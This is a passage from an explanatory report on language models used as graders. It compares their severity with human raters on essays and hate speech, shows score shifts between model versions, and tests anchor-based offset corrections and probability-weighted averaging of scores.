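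| Sachdeva and Boudol | 9 models | Hate speech | Readier to flag |

The models that graded essays gave lower numbers than people did, and the models that rated hate speech gave higher ones, so a habit of giving high or low numbers can't explain both results. Both groups were strict with the writer, but the studies differ in too many ways to show that recent models are generally strict.

Severity can also vary by criterion within one task. A conference abstract from April 2026, also titled *Judging the Judges*, compares how a language model and a human expert rated school writing. Their overall severity was about the same, so checking only the total scores would not have revealed that the model was relatively lenient about the development of ideas and relatively harsh about spelling, grammar and other conventions.

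The evidence of leniency comes mainly from older models grading text written by other models, while the newer models in the table graded text written by people. We therefore can't tell whether newer models are stricter or models grade text like their own more leniently.

Leniency seems to depend on the grader, the task and the instructions. In the essay audit, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed some models' severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Rewording the instructions changed the models' order from lenient to harsh only a little in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89), but more in English (0.56). An offset measured with one set of instructions may therefore be wrong for another.

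### When the grader gets an update

A human rater's severity usually drifts gradually, but a model's severity can change suddenly when its provider replaces the model. The essay audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays.

| Change | Shift in the average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
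| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and their direction varied even within one provider. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its students' average score fall by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed.

If Sonnet 4.5 scored last year's answers and Sonnet 4.6 scored this year's, a reward model could learn to penalise whatever style has become more common, as it could when human raters drift.

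A developer can detect a shift by having both versions score the same anchor responses. In the audit, the per-essay differences between two versions' scores had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points. With 20 essays and a standard deviation of 104, the average difference has a standard error of 23 points, so a 133-point shift is easy to detect. The 19-point shift is harder to detect because, even with a standard deviation of 47, the standard error is 10.5 points with 20 essays, and reducing it below 5 takes about 100 essays. In simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time.

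The older version has to score the anchors while it is still available. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 midway through his study, after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones.

### Correcting a model's offset

Sunkavalli also tested how well human-scored anchor essays could correct the models' ENEM scores. The table shows the typical error on other essays, averaged over the models.

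| Correction | Number of anchors | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Add a constant | 10 | 167 |
| Add a constant | 30 | 162 |
| Add a constant | 100 | 160 |
| Adjust offset and slope | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of scores | 100 | 178 |

Ten anchors were enough to get most of the improvement that a constant correction can provide. Adjusting the slope too may have helped slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. Matching the whole distribution did worse, probably because 100 essays are too few to estimate its shape.

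Even the best correction only reduced the error from 191 to 154 points, which removes about a third of the squared error. Some of the remaining error is random error in the human scores, which no correction to the model can remove. The rest comes from disagreements about particular essays.

The remaining errors matter when a school or developer uses a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human score but failed on Nova Lite's. Adding a constant estimated from 100 anchors reduced this to 10%, but the share that failed on the human score and passed on the model's rose from 1% to 16%. The two scores still disagreed on pass or fail for about a quarter of the essays.

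### Using the whole distribution of scores

A language model calculates a probability for every token it could produce next. When it gives a score of 4, it may also have put considerable probability on 3 or 5. Liu and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate an average:

score = Σ_s s × p(s)

Here s is each possible score and p(s) is its probability. Suppose a model's most likely score for two responses is 4.

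| Response | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 4 | Chance of a 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4.2 |
| Second | 35% | 60% | 5% | 3.7 |

The two responses tie on their most likely score, but the first is half a point ahead on the average. If a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, a developer can approximate the average by randomly sampling the score many times. Liu and colleagues did this 20 times per summary for GPT-4.

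The benefit depended on the model and the scale. The average raised GPT-3.5's rank correlation with human ratings of summaries from 0.35 to 0.40, but GPT-4's only from 0.50 to 0.51. When Stureborg and colleagues averaged ten of GPT-4's scores, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.40 on a scale from 1 to 5, but fell from 0.43 to 0.39 on a scale from 1 to 10. They had turned off random sampling for the single scores and turned it on for the averages, so the extra randomness may have caused the fall.

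Researchers still average a model's possible scores, weighted by the probability it gives each one. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) did this with GPT-4o to score answers from 0 to 100 for safety and coherence. If the model puts 60% on 30 and 40% on 40, the answer scores 34. But the average can hide a split between very different scores. If a model puts half its probability on 0 and half on 100, the answer scores 50, even though the model gave middling scores no probability. A developer could send such answers to a person to grade.

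Averaging doesn't correct severity, because if a model's whole distribution is a point too low, its average is too. Averaging can also compress the scores slightly, since the average is 5 out of 5 only when the whole distribution is on 5. The developer should settle on the instructions, the scale and the method of averaging before scoring the anchors, because changing any of them can change the offset.

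The newest graders in these studies include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone using a later model should measure its severity again, because scores in the essay audit changed a lot between versions.
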